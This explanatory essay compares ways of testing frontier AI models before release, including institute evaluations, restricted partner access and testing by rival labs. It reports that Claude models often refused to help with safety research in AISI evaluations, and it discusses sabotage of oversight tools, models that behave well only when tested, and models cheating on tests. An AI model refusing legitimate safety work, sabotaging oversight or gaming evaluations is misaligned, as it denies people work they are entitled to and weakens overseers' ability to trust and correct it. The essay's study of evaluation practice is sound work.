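Government institutes and independent evaluators have had the pre-release access that the 2025 exercise lacked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before Anthropic released it, along with two older Claude models. In AISI's simulations, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI lab and had chances to weaken safeguards or plant subtle bugs in tools for overseeing other models.

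Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave the full account in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which also covered an OpenAI model. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research at all. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that can might behave well only during tests. The paper appeared in April 2026, more than four months after Anthropic launched Opus 4.5. An institute can warn a lab privately before a launch, but the public may not see the findings until much later.

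An independent evaluator can also get access to more than the model itself. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, METR read all the text that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic seems very unlikely to show that text to OpenAI.

The main weakness of these arrangements is that labs can decline them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that a US executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily show the government unreleased models. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol for the government that month but called this a "short-term step" that it did not expect to become standard. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have since been expanding their work with outside evaluators,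 but found many doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism if they need a lab's goodwill to see its next model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

A lab can also let chosen organisations use a model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had declined to release generally because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, partners used it to find and fix flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source code.

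Anthropic's named launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, rivals that train their own models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among them, though Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, most of which it did not identify.

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July that members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models with one another. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are all members, so Mythos Preview is at least a partial exception. But the four named rivals had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to, which gave them a stake in its success that OpenAI and xAI did not have. Anthropic's choice is therefore evidence that a lab will trust some competitors with a restricted model, but weak evidence that it would trust its closest ones.

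The programme also had a different purpose from a safety test. Partners learned how well the model could attack and repair software, but nobody asked them to judge whether Anthropic should release it.

| Arrangement | Depth of access | Independence | Speed | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals test each other | Released models with some filters relaxed | Low, because the tester sells a competing model | Weeks of testing, after negotiations that may fail | High, because the tester can use what it learns |
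| An institute or independent evaluator tests before release | Unreleased models, sometimes with internal documents | Higher, but the tester relies on labs for access | Days or weeks of testing, and sometimes months until publication | Moderate, mainly through leaks and staff who change jobs |
| Chosen organisations use a restricted model | Long, practical use, but no internal documents | Low, because the lab picks its partners | Quick, since partners can start before any public launch | High if rivals are among the partners |

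The second of the three arrangements is the best for deciding whether a model is safe to launch, because its testers see the most and have no competing product to sell. Rivals could still contribute their experience of building such models, which an institute lacks.

### Whether rivals make good judges

Elon Musk has made the best-known case for testing by rivals. In July 2026 he proposed that labs give rivals a week or two with each new model before launch, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was fit for release, and wanted the government to step in only if a lab ignored a warning. In September he added a shared set of safety tests that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies would run on one another's models. He called the alternative "grading your own homework"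 (quoted in Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

One objection is that a lab testing a competitor's model would benefit from a bad result, for example if its own launch were a week away and the rival had to postpone. Ehsan raises the opposite danger, that two dominant labs could approve each other's models and make life harder for smaller companies without improving safety. Each would have reason to be lenient because the other would soon be testing its model.

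The 2025 reports show little sign of hostility. OpenAI's researchers reported grading errors that had made Claude look worse than it was, and Anthropic rated o3 above its own flagship. But neither lab had a launch that depended on the results, so their fairness is a poor guide to how they would behave if their findings could delay a competitor's release. The published results also don't rule out that the labs were too polite to each other.

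Musk's argument about expertise is stronger. People who have watched their own model learn to cheat on a test know where to look for the same fault in another. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's less conventional scenarios gave it extra confidence in how its models behaved outside the areas it usually tested. Yet a lab could share much of that knowledge without access to the rival's model by giving its tests to AISI or METR, which would run them before the launch and tell the maker the results. The testing lab would lose the chance to follow up on a strange answer, which is often how testers find the worst faults. It would also learn far less about the new model.

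Agreements between rivals also carry legal risks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, and that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements. Sharing test results is very different from agreeing to slow down, but a pact that let one lab block another's launch would be much closer to such an agreement. Musk's plan is therefore safer legally if the testing lab can warn of dangers but the maker alone decides when to release.

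### A rival asks for two weeks before a launch

Suppose lab B's safety team asks lab A for two weeks of access to A's next flagship model, the longest period Musk suggested. Lab A would like B to find any dangerous faults but learn as little else as possible. A's access policy has to specify who may do what, with which data, and until when.

Lab A could begin by giving personal API keys to six named testers from Lab B. If someone uses a key to write software, A will know whom to ask. To keep the testers from passing what they learn to B's product teams, A might also bar them from working on B's product launches for three months. Companies planning a merger use similar groups, known as clean teams, to examine each other's confidential figures. The restriction would be hard on B because the people best qualified to test A's model are probably the ones B needs to test its own.

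Permitted tasks are hard to define because tests for dangerous skills partly measure general ability. The policy could allow tests for jailbreaks, deception and dangerous skills, and forbid programming work and tests run to get scores for the comparison table B publishes at launch. But Anthropic's sabotage results in 2025 reflected how capable each model was as an agent, as well as how well it hid what it was doing. Similarly, if B learns that A's new model can break into a well-defended network, it also learns a good deal about how well the model programs.

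A ban on training is hard to enforce. Suppose lab A limits lab B to 10,000 test runs. That isn't a generous limit, since OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak test alone would use about 1,200 of them. But the Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers started with only about 5,000. A limit high enough for serious testing therefore also allows some distillation. Refusals and short answers to trick questions would be of little use for training B's model, but records of long agent tasks could be useful. Lab A could watermark the answers and check B's next model for traces, and the contract should let it do so.

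The same limit restricts what B can find. If the model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, B will almost certainly see it. If it happens once in 100,000, B's chance of seeing it even once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%. After launch, a million uses a day would produce such behaviour about ten times daily. Two quiet weeks would be good evidence against common faults but not against rare ones.

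Lab A wants to keep logs of Lab B's requests so that it can check for forbidden uses, but Lab B wants them deleted to protect its private tests. The abandoned 2026 deal addressed only B's concern, by having each lab promise not to keep the other's data. If that promise covered logs, a provider that later suspected distillation would have had little to examine. An outside evaluator could instead hold the logs for, say, 90 days after launch, and open them only if one lab accused the other of breaking the rules. B would also need to keep examples of the faults it found to support its conclusions.

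Both labs published their own findings in 2025, which is a sensible starting point. For a test before launch, Lab B could report serious faults to Lab A within a day and publish nothing until 30 days after release. Lab A could remove technical secrets but not the finding. Labs and evaluators already disagree about what counts as a secret and what counts as a finding, so the policy should name someone outside both companies to decide.

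Reciprocal access is difficult to time. If lab A launches in March and lab B in September, A has to reveal its model six months before it gets anything back, and B might change its mind in August. A could ask for a written commitment with a penalty. But a firm promise of return access also gives B more reason to be lenient when it tests A's model, so A might be better off asking B to submit its next model to the same independent evaluator.

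The end date is the simplest part. The keys should stop working automatically on launch day so that testers can't keep using the model for other work. But expiring keys can't stop the six testers from telling their managers when Lab A plans to launch and roughly how good the model is. If they do, Lab B could move up its own launch or cut its prices before Lab A launches, and Lab A would probably never be able to prove that the leak was the reason.

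B also might not have tested the version that customers get, because A may correct the model in the last week, and a correction can introduce a new fault. The policy could require A to report such changes and give B time to repeat its most important tests, but that would use up part of the two weeks.

A serious discovery would cause the most trouble. If lab B reports a dangerous fault in lab A's model on day 12, A can postpone the launch or go ahead with a written warning in its files. Musk said that a lab's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised an alarm. That risk might make A more careful, but A's lawyers might equally advise against letting B test the model at all.
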